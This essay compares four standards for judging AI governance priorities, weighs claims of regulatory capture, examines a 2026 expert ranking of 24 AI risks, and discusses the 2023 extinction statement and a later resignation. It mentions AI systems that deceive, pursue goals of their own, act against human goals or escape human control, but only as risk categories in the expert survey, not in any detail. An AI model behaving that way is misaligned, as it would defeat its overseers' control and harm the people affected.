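# Competing standards for judging whether AI governance priorities are set rightly

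## What it means to set AI governance priorities rightly

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, regulators, technical standards and companies' own rules. The risks vary widely. A hiring tool may reject applicants because of their sex or race, a chatbot may harm a child who confides in it, and a criminal may use a model to break into a hospital's computers. Some researchers also fear that a future system could escape human control. No government or company has the people, money or legislative time to deal with all these risks at once, so each ranks them, whether or not it publishes the ranking.

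When the ranking of AI governance priorities changes, some observers usually welcome a correction while others allege capture, meaning roughly that industry has bent policy to its own ends. Both groups assume a standard for judging which priorities are right. People who argue about AI policy use at least four such standards, often without saying which.

### What counts as a priority

A governing body's priorities are the AI risks it puts first when it divides limited law-making time, staff, money and binding duties. Speeches are a poor guide to these priorities. A legislature ranks risks when it takes up one bill and leaves another for next year, or when it gives companies six months to comply with one duty and three years to comply with another. A regulator ranks them in its staffing plan and budget. The drafters of a code rank them when they write that companies must assess one risk and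 may assess another, because a firm short of time will do the required assessment and probably skip the optional one.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) mention several recent decisions of this kind in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. The British government delayed its AI bill. The US administration halted enforcement over Meta's alleged misuse of its users' financial data. Birhane and colleagues also allege that the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) weakened the text at each stage until its human-rights protections were optional.

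A regulator that treats every risk alike is still setting priorities. If it has 100 staff and assigns ten to each of ten risks, it has decided that a minor risk deserves as much work as a grave one, and it may have left every team too small to finish an investigation. Waiting for better evidence is also a choice, because the old allocation stays in force in the meantime and someone is worse off as a result.

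### Capture and the public interest

The idea of capture comes from the study of older industries. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. He was thinking of established firms that use licences and similar rules to keep newcomers out. Later writers have widened the idea, some of them greatly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which discusses the influence of large technology companies on legislation, quotes a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is any process by which special interests influence state intervention in any of its forms. On its own, that definition would count all successful lobbying as capture, even when it leaves the public better off.

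*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence on US policy, defines capture more narrowly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes policy failures that companies did not influence, as well as company influence that does not harm the public. Some influence benefits the public, because companies know things about their models that officials do not. The definition also covers rules that are too weak. Most of the experts interviewed for the study worried about weak or absent regulation, and only three talked about companies using regulation against their competitors.

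The definition relies on "the public interest", which is hard to specify. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about which goals regulation should serve, and the experts named 14 distinct goals, including community empowerment, competitiveness and legal certainty. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Even the near-agreement on preventing harm leaves open which harms should come first. Wei and colleagues decline to settle which outcomes would properly count as capture, because the goals are contested and sometimes conflict. However, one outcome they say might count is regulation that gives some goals too much weight and others too little, which amounts to setting priorities wrongly.

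Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, put the burden of proof on whoever alleges capture. The accuser should offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that other people could show to be wrong, because a definition that nothing could contradict is useless for this purpose. The accuser must also defend the model with reasons, since any account of the common good involves values. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, that the industry intended this, and that it acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss do not choose a model themselves. They note that some people would measure the public interest by what democratic majorities repeatedly decide, and others by welfare economics, which weighs the gains and losses of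 everyone a policy affects.

The demand for proof of intent is strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will make them miss some real cases of capture. They think false alarms are the more common mistake. If neighbours heard a father and son quarrel a few days before the father was murdered, the quarrel is a reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him. In their view, much writing about capture offers only this kind of evidence.

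The charge of capture combines a claim about influence with a claim that the outcome departs from the public interest. Investigators can find traces of influence in lobbying registers, officials' diaries and the careers of people who move between ministries and companies, although Wei and colleagues relied on anonymous interviews because most of the relevant information never becomes public. Judging whether the outcome departs from the public interest requires a standard, which these records cannot provide. Each claim can be true or false independently of the other, so there are four possible cases.

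| | The outcome departs from the public interest | The outcome serves the public interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Interested influence caused the shift** | Capture | A right priority that somebody lobbied for |
| **Interested influence did not cause the shift** | A wrong priority, but no capture | A right priority that owes nothing to lobbying |

Examples of wrong priorities without regulatory capture are easy to find. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that Facebook let advertisers target housing ads by race. The expert said technology companies could break long-standing rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply the law. If that fully explains what happened, the neglect was serious but did not involve capture.

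Priorities that companies lobby for can also be right. Another interviewee suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that their competitors have to spend as much. The motive is selfish, but the public may still gain if the practice is sensible, such as testing a model before release. Showing that an industry profits from a decision therefore proves little. Carpenter and Moss cite a warning by the economist Roger Noll that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

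Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. An AI office may well be worth keeping, then, even if special interests have skewed its priorities.

The accusers start from very different ideas of the public interest. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) object that the EU AI Act and similar texts put growth and innovation before justice, equity and collective welfare, which they blame partly on corporate lobbying. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory of capture, in which moral campaigners lend respectability to rules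 that profit others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because lawyers, media companies, healthcare and education, whose incomes AI threatens, could also influence it. Carpenter and Moss allow for this worry, since they use "industry" as shorthand for any special interest with the means to distort a rule.

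These charges cannot all rest on the same public interest. Ericson and colleagues at least state theirs openly enough for an opponent to attack it, as Carpenter and Moss ask. An essay in Democracy Journal considers the worry that talk of capture is often a disguised accusation of bad faith that distracts people from the merits of a policy. It answers that disagreement about the public interest is normal in a democracy and people have to muddle through. That seems right, but only when accusers disclose which public interest they mean, because otherwise people can argue only about motives.

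### Four standards

Under the expected-harm standard, a governing body should put first the work that most reduces expected harm for a given amount of effort. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. An enormous risk may therefore rank low if nobody knows how to reduce it. To apply the standard, an official needs estimates of probability, severity and how well the remedy works, along with a common unit for comparing a lost job with a lost life. The standard judges forecast outcomes, so who made the decision matters only indirectly. The longtermist standard uses the same calculation but counts the interests of all future people in full, so a tiny reduction in the chance of human extinction can outweigh very large harms in the present.

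Under the procedural standard, priorities are right if they were set through a fair, public and accountable procedure with democratic authority. The evidence includes the deciding body's legal mandate, its published reasons, its consultation records and the power of a court or parliament to reverse its decision. Priorities that meet this standard can still lead to bad outcomes.

On the representation standard, priorities are right only if the people affected by the decision had an effective voice in it, though such a voice is not enough to make the priorities right. The relevant evidence is who was present, who spoke, and whether anything changed as a result. Wei and colleagues report that in 2023 industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI, and that AI companies accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. These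 figures establish unequal access, but they do not show that everyone else went unheard. The representation standard also tests procedure, but a process can meet it and fail the procedural standard, or the reverse. An elected parliament may decide lawfully and in public after listening only to companies, while a perfectly balanced citizens' forum may have no authority to decide anything.

The rights-based standard starts with people whose rights are being violated now. Under this standard, a larger total of uncertain or future benefits does not automatically outweigh their claim. Its defenders look for complaints, court findings, laws that state the right in question and, above all, identified victims. These are known individuals who suffer the harm, as opposed to statistical victims, the unknown people whom a risk is expected to harm. The standard judges outcomes without adding them up.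 Few people hold that one violated right should block action against any catastrophe, so a defender of this standard needs to explain where the limit lies.

### One staffing decision under all four

In a hypothetical AI office with 100 staff, months of lobbying by companies that build large models cause the director to move 30 staff from investigating biased hiring tools to testing models for cyber misuse.

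Under the expected-harm standard, the answer depends on numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the 30 investigators prevent 3,000 unjust rejections a year, each of which would cost an applicant €20,000 in lost pay, for a total of €60 million. Suppose also that a major cyberattack carried out with a model's help would cost €10 billion and has a 2% chance of happening in any year. If the new testers can cut that chance to 1%, they prevent an expected loss of €100 million a year, and the director was right. If they can only cut it to 1.6%, they prevent €40 million, and she was wrong. The two uses of the staff are equally valuable if the testers cut the chance by 0.6 percentage points. The lobbying doesn't affect this calculation, but it is a good reason to find out who supplied the 2% estimate. A longtermist would reach the same answer unless such an attack could help cause something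 irreversible, in which case that possibility might outweigh everything else.

Someone who applies the procedural standard judges the move by how the office decided on it. The move is acceptable, despite the lobbying, if the office published a draft plan, took comments, gave reasons and answered to a parliamentary committee that could have overruled it. It fails the standard if the director made up her mind at private dinners and announced nothing, even if she was right about the risk. Carpenter and Moss similarly suggest that deregulation through channels voters have sanctioned is less likely to be capture than deregulation a regulator starts on its own.

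The move fares worse under the representation standard. The model companies had a say, but rejected job applicants, as far as the story goes, did not. Nor did hospital patients, who might be the main victims of a cyberattack and would perhaps have supported the move. A consultation could fix this if it came before the decision and could change it.

Under the rights-based standard the move is probably wrong too, for a different reason. Some of the applicants are identifiable people with open complaints. They are already legally entitled to equal treatment, and the office has withdrawn the staff who were going to enforce it. On this view, reducing expected losses elsewhere by €40 million does not justify that. The verdict could change if the remaining staff could handle every open complaint, or if the danger from cyber misuse were so serious and imminent that keeping the testers from working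 on it would abandon other people's rights.

Whether this was capture depends on the standard applied, though the companies' influence is the same in each case. Someone who counts expected harm and believes the 1% figure will say the companies lobbied for a priority that was right, while a defender of the applicants' rights will call it capture. The table fits the two standards that judge procedure a little less neatly. Under those standards, how the companies got what they wanted is part of what makes the outcome wrong, so an investigator cannot fully answer the question about influence and leave the question about the public interest for later.

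### Disputes about facts and disputes about standards

Two officials who quarrel over those 30 posts may disagree about a fact. Both might count expected harm, but one thinks that testing would cut the risk by a full percentage point while the other thinks 0.4. A trial of the testing methods, or a few years' record of attacks, could resolve their dispute. They may instead accept all the same numbers but disagree about the standard, because one of them holds that no such sum is an adequate answer to the applicants. More data will not settle that disagreement.

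Asking each of them whether a different number would change their mind shows roughly which kind of dispute it is. An official who would keep the investigators on hiring cases even if testing removed the cyber risk entirely is not objecting to the forecast.

Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values are hard to separate in practice. For example, the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is a question of fact, but the evidence is so thin that informed people may disagree about it for a long time. People can mistake this lasting disagreement for a clash of values. They may also attack an opponent's probabilities when they really object to weighing people's claims by probability at all. Someone who thinks rights can be overridden when the stakes are high enough also has to care about the numbers, at least when the stakes are near that limit.

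### What a count of capture takes for granted

Birhane and colleagues have tried to count capture in AI policy. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and private meetings to bribery and the hyping of technologies, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had assembled because the articles dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two annotators read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped partly on 44 and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences. They found 249 instances, 79 in the smaller set and 170 in the Reuters set, where only 11 articles contained none.

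Most of these instances do not yet count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. A report that a company lobbied a minister is relevant to the table's question about influence, but only as evidence that the company tried to influence policy. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how far capture extends and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms changed any regulatory outcome. Anyone who still calls these instances capture must already have a view of the public interest.

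Birhane and colleagues describe regulation as a protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and hold that regulators should always put such core public values first. They cite surveys as evidence that the public agrees, including a British one in which 72% of respondents said they needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. In their summary, they describe capture as the process by which public bodies come to act "in the interest of corporations rather than people". They therefore count the arguments that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or weakens competitiveness as narratives that rationalise capture. One of their labels covers governments that adopt the industry's framing. Another covers the irrational mixing of private interests with public benefits, and an annotator could apply it only after deciding that a supposed public benefit was not one.

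An economist who believed that slow innovation leads to deaths would read many of the same articles and think the companies had a fair point. Of the four standards, the study relies mainly on rights. It also appeals to public opinion, which comes closer to the procedural standard but does not quite meet it, because a poll is not a decision by anyone with authority. The study's view may well be correct, but the figure of 249 cannot support it, because the study used that view in producing the figure.

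The definition of capture also affects how alarmed one should be. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Two years earlier, Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that anyone had already captured US policy, and most of their interviewees did not think anyone had. Events in between may explain part of the disagreement, but a stricter definition would have produced some of it anyway.

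The count is easier to defend where it covers violations and contentious readings of existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, which were the most common group of mechanisms apart from the shaping of public debate. In those cases a legislature had already said what the public interest required, so a critic who points to a breach does not have to supply her own standard. She still has to defend the law against anyone who thinks it set the wrong priorities.

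## The 2026 expert ranking of AI risks by expected harm

One way to judge a set of priorities is to estimate how much harm each AI risk will do and check whether the largest risks get the most attention. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected such estimates for 24 risks from 272 specialists. Dangerous capabilities, racing between developers, and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest. Discrimination and loss of privacy were not in the top five. A regulator that followed the ranking would probably move staff from hiring cases to cyber testing, as the director of the imaginary AI office did. Whether it should follow the ranking depends on how well the scores measure expected harm, and on whether expected harm is the right thing to measure.

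### Probability, size and effort

When a risk could lead to several outcomes, its expected harm is the sum of their sizes, each multiplied by its probability:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + (p₃ × h₃) + …

Suppose a risk has an 80% chance of killing nobody, a 15% chance of killing 100 people and a 5% chance of killing 10,000. Its expected harm is 0 + 15 + 500 = 515 deaths. Nearly all of that comes from the least likely outcome, which is why people who use this standard spend so much time on rare disasters.

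Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. As they describe it, organisations should rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. The second step doesn't follow from the aim of preventing the most harm. For that, an official needs to know how much harm a given amount of work would prevent:

priority = (expected harm without the work − expected harm with it) ÷ effort

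In an invented example, an AI-assisted attack has a 2% chance of killing a million people, so its expected harm is 20,000 deaths. That is 40 times the expected harm of faulty medical software that is certain to kill 500. An agency has €10 million to spend. Spent on fixing the software, the money would halve the deaths and save 250 people. Spent on preventing the attack, it would lower the probability from 2% to 1.99% and prevent 100 expected deaths. The software should come first unless the money could cut the probability of the attack by more than 0.025 percentage points.

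A risk's tractability, meaning how far effort can reduce it, usually changes as the work goes on. If a second €10 million would save only 50 more people from the software, the agency should spend it on the attack. Under the expected-harm standard, it therefore tends to be best to split effort among risks. Splitting it in proportion to expected harm is best only in special cases, such as when each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of every risk.

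Whether a risk is tractable also depends on the remedy. Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate might call for restrictions on deployment, a moratorium on frontier development, or measures that help society adapt. A risk could therefore be a low priority for spending on safety tests but a high priority for a ban. Research into a remedy can be worth funding even before one exists, although its benefit is especially hard to estimate.

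### Three rounds of questions

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague or going along with the majority. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the researchers sent out the experts' comments, summaries of those comments, and charts of the answers. They also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but may have encouraged some experts to leave them unchanged.

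The researchers found candidates through a database of conference attendees and authors, nominations by participants, professional networks and a public form on which anyone could volunteer. To qualify, a candidate needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people the researchers invited from the database or after a nomination, 163 took part.

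The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 range from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

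The researchers described each level in ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the instructions were to use the highest level that applied, according to the *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online display of the results by MIT FutureTech, which took part in the study.

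Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular budget, and they accept that the experts may have imagined different policies.

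### What the experts estimated

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

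| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
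| False information that AI systems spread unintentionally | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

The first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the order within the top five means very little. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more but are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. These intervals reflect how much the panel's answers varied, so even a narrow interval would not show that the panel was right.

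Discrimination and privacy were outside the top five risks by severity, and neither was among the five that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe with mitigation. The experts' comments suggest why. One expert on discrimination expected biased systems in hiring, credit, insurance, healthcare and criminal justice to harm millions of people, and put 70 points on "substantial" harm, 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic". An expert on privacy expected frequent large leaks of personal data but thought a catastrophe would be rare, since somebody would have to link data from several sectors and exploit it for a long time. Both thought serious harm was more or less certain but expected little of it to reach the top of the scale.

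Mitigation lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. All 24 still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risks that stayed above 10% were dangerous capabilities, weapons, power centralisation and two from outside the top five by severity, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The gap between the two scenarios is the closest the study comes to measuring tractability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity Rankings*, another online display, even orders the risks by how much mitigation lowers their mean severity. Saeri and colleagues are more cautious, saying that a large drop might mean that a risk is easy to reduce, that work on it is already under way, or that it had further to fall. The last explanation can't fully explain the results, because competitive dynamics started with a lower chance of catastrophe than dangerous capabilities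 and fell by about as much in absolute terms. This was a 58% reduction, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities. The experts may believe that racing responds well to policy, or those who rated it may have imagined a more ambitious policy.

Nobody estimated what mitigating each risk would cost, so the experts supplied a rough numerator for the second formula above but no denominator. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they prioritised by perceived danger without a cost-benefit analysis.

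They still draw strong conclusions from the danger, noting that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and require action. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation in *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), an MIT Sloan press release about the study. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, calls for stronger mitigation, enforceable rules and international coordination. This may be good advice, and it would support a larger total budget for AI safety, but it is less help in dividing that budget. If 18 risks are intolerable, a tolerability limit would require a regulator to act on all 18 at once, but the regulator needs a ranking because it can't do that.

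Combining the 18 figures would also be a mistake. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but MIT Sloan warns against this kind of calculation because the categories overlap. A terrorist designing a bioweapon with a model's help would fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so a budget that followed the list mechanically would pay twice to prevent the same scenario.

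### A severity score is not a quantity of harm

On the severity scale for financial loss, each level is roughly a hundred times the one below, or more. Level 3 runs from $1 million to $100 million, level 4 from $100 million to $10 billion, and level 5 from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. The mean severity is calculated as if the steps between levels were equal.

Ranking risks by mean severity can put them in the wrong order. A risk that is certain to cause a level 3 loss has a mean severity of 3 and an expected loss of at most $100 million. A risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic also has a mean severity of 3, but its expected loss is at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times as much. A risk that is certain to cause a level 4 loss scores higher than either, though its expected loss is at most $10 billion.

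The chance of catastrophe is a better guide to expected harm than mean severity, at least when harm is measured in money. A 10% chance of a catastrophic loss adds at least $10 billion to the expected loss. The other 90% adds at most $9 billion, even if all of it falls on level 4, the level just below catastrophic. Misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values, isn't in the top five by mean severity, but it has about a 17% chance of catastrophe and ranks ahead of false information by that measure.

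More seriously, the "catastrophic" level covers harms of very different sizes, including both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion. To compare deaths with money, governments use the value of a statistical life, the sum they count as the benefit of preventing one expected death. If that value is $13 million, for illustration, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, less than 1% of a million. The scale can even rank a smaller harm above a larger one. Judged by deaths alone, a disaster that killed 900,000 people would count as "severe", one level below a purely financial loss of $100 billion. Financial losses that large also kill people indirectly, but there would have to be a very large number of these deaths to make the two harms equal.

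Saeri and colleagues know that the levels do not match across areas. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths. They tested the scale on six experts beforehand and argue that any single scale for 24 risks will be imprecise. That is a fair defence of the survey, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide whether risk A is twice or 200 times as bad as risk B, and the answer could easily decide where staff should go.

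The treatment of steady losses matters especially for discrimination. Experts were asked how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, which they could read as asking about the worst single event or the total. One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the losses from biased models below $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophe, yet the expert quoted earlier gave discrimination no chance of being catastrophic. The two may have disagreed about the facts or just read the question differently.

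Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Some formulas that doctors use to estimate kidney function overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then receive fewer transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The expert estimated that this causes perhaps dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance would not cover. The expected-harm standard requires this comparison because it measures the difference that a technology or rule makes. If the realistic alternative is no test at all, the formula may save lives overall and still leave one group of patients worse off than everyone else, giving them a complaint that the total does not reflect.

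### The panel and the period

Different groups of experts rated different risks. Eighty-four experts claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, 100 of discrimination and 34 of environmental harm. The groups overlapped, but no single panel compared all the risks. If specialists tend to think their own subject especially dangerous, and some groups do so more than others, the ranking will partly reflect those differences. Saeri and colleagues mention that specialists may have heightened concern, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry more than colleagues who don't.

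They add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. If every group on the panel exaggerated by the same factor, the order of the risks would not change, but how they compare with present harms might. Investigators can count some of today's fraud losses and rejected job applications, whereas estimates of the chance of a catastrophic misuse of AI rest mainly on judgment. Halving all the estimates based on judgment would leave the counted harms the same size, so several of them could move up the list.

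Industry did not dominate the panel. Of the experts whose type of organisation is known, nine (about 4%) worked for frontier AI companies and 45% worked for universities. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or the analysis. The panel also assigned the greatest responsibility for reducing the risks to governments and developers of general-purpose models, a finding that developers are unlikely to have lobbied for. Someone who thinks the ranking neglects present victims would therefore find it hard to blame industry influence, and would do better to object to the use of expected harm as the standard.

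The panel was also geographically narrow. About 79% of the experts whose region is known came from North America or Europe, while two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. This could affect the estimates. One expert remarked that gaps in data and governance would especially harm speakers of less widely used languages and countries with little digital infrastructure, but few people on the panel were in a position to know this first-hand.

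Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to reason from visible trends and long enough for AI capabilities to change substantially. This horizon favours risks that would strike quickly. A danger with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 30% chance in the decade after would look minor, even if now were the only good time to prevent it. The horizon also understates slow changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, and leaves out nearly all the future people whom longtermists want to count.

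### What happened when environmental officials ranked risks

The US Environmental Protection Agency had made a similar attempt decades earlier. Its 1987 report *Unfinished Business* ranked 31 environmental problems and found that the agency's programmes followed public concern more closely than estimated risk. In 1990 advisers urged the agency to follow risk. The expected-harm standard strongly supports this advice, because if the public fears a small danger and is indifferent to a large one, an agency that follows public concern will fail to prevent deaths it could have prevented.

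This argument works best when concern and risk differ because the public has the facts wrong. The Delphi study suggests this isn't always the reason, because the experts' own concerns differed from the risk scores. When all 272 experts could pick up to three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, though it ranked only 20th by severity. Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have reacted to whatever was salient outside their own fields, or may have cared about things the severity scale did not fully capture. In the first case an agency should correct for the concern, but in the second, correcting for it would discard information.

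The legal scholar Donald Hornstein and advocates of environmental justice objected that a ranking by total risk ignores who bears the harm. For example, pollution from two factories might cause ten deaths a year each, with the first factory's victims scattered across a country and the second's all living in one poor district that already has three other factories. The expected harm is the same, but many people would want the agency to deal with the second factory first.

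A defender of the ranking can reply by giving extra weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. If each death in the poor district counts one and a half times, the second factory scores 15 and goes first. This adjustment is sensible, but the figure of one and a half can't come from a study of pollution. Somebody has to choose it and justify it to the people elsewhere who will wait longer as a result.

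### Whether ordinary risk analysis can settle the argument

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, who write about the ethics of AI, have proposed settling disputes over AI risks by ordinary risk analysis. The proposal has a lot of merit because many disputes over AI priorities involve people who have never written down how likely they think a harm is, how bad it would be or what could prevent it. If they did, some would find that they agree, and others would learn which evidence to look for. Calling a risk "speculative" or "already here" is no substitute for this analysis, since a speculative risk may be worth a great deal of effort and a present one may be nearly impossible to reduce.

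The natural reply is that risk analysis already assumes the expected-harm standard, or something close to it. An analyst who multiplies each harm by its probability and compares the results has accepted that a small chance of a large loss can outweigh an injury that is certain to happen to a known person.

Saeri and colleagues had to make value judgments before any expert in their Delphi study gave a probability. Their scale puts institutionalised discrimination and the systematic suppression of voters at the same level as between one and 99 deaths. They ask how many deaths would be equivalent to suppressing voters and undermining democratic institutions. They needed an answer to run the survey, so they adapted existing scales of harm. Other answers would have been just as consistent with the facts, and some would have given a different ranking.

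They also describe the panel's disagreements about who is exposed to a risk as largely factual, and those about who is responsible for it as largely about values. This suggests a more modest version of Sætra and Danaher's proposal, in which risk analysis narrows a dispute to the questions that depend on values but doesn't resolve them. That would probably still settle many public arguments about AI.

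### Governing by the ranking

An official who accepts the expected-harm standard should welcome the study but not use it to set budgets. The top five risks are good candidates for a closer look at which remedies work and what they cost. Until then, moving staff from a moderate risk with a proven remedy to one of them could increase expected harm. If nothing better is available, the chance of catastrophe is a more useful measure than the mean severity. A longtermist would add that a five-year horizon is far too short.

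By the procedural standard, the ranking has no authority of its own, because nobody elected the 272 experts and no parliament can overrule them. The researchers did publish their data and explain their method, which is more than many ministries do when they rank risks. If a legislature debated the list, heard objections and gave reasons for adopting parts of it, the resulting priorities would be legitimate even where they departed from the experts' order. The legislature would also have to decide how much weight to give public opinion, which the study did not measure.

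The ranking does worse by the representation standard. The experts judged that users and other people affected by AI were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. One panellist wrote that a person refused a loan is neither the developer nor the user of the system, and is more exposed than the bank. But the researchers recruited panellists for their professional knowledge and reserved no places for users or other affected people. Some panellists have no doubt lost money to a scam or been turned down by a hiring algorithm, but they weren't chosen for that reason. A panel of affected people might have ranked the risks in the same order. They would still have had no effective voice in the decision if a government used the list without asking them.

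A defender of the rights-based standard would object that the ranking lists discrimination as one of 24 risks. On this view, a rejected applicant's claim to have the law enforced doesn't weaken when a panel raises its estimate of the harm from cyberattacks. The ranking could reasonably guide how a regulator uses the money and staff left after meeting such claims. It could also help identify a danger grave enough to override them, but the defender would want the case for doing so made openly for a particular danger, with evidence that the diverted staff could reduce it.

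## The 2023 extinction statement and the longtermist standard

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability of extinction and no reason for making it a priority. Some of its defenders point to the billions of people now alive who could die, and others to the far larger number who might never be born. Which of these reasons one accepts partly determines how high the risk should rank and how much a government should spend on reducing it.

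### The signatories and their critics

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Other signatories included specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia.

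Two months earlier, Elon Musk and others had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development (Los Angeles Times, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, 2023). The new statement proposed no pause, law or budget, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further and called for as much international effort as the world had devoted to the risk of nuclear war. The release also described addressing the harms AI already causes as crucial. The statement itself doesn't compare extinction with discrimination, fraud or any other AI risk.

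The newspaper asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is. Critics suspected a second motive. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarises their charge that talk of extinction suits technology companies by drawing attention away from demonstrated harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today.

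The signatures show that company heads wanted governments to worry about extinction. A charge of capture also requires evidence that their influence changed policy and harmed the public, which the signatures don't provide.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The charge that such warnings are marketing became harder to defend in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives use milder words in public than in private. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before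 any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

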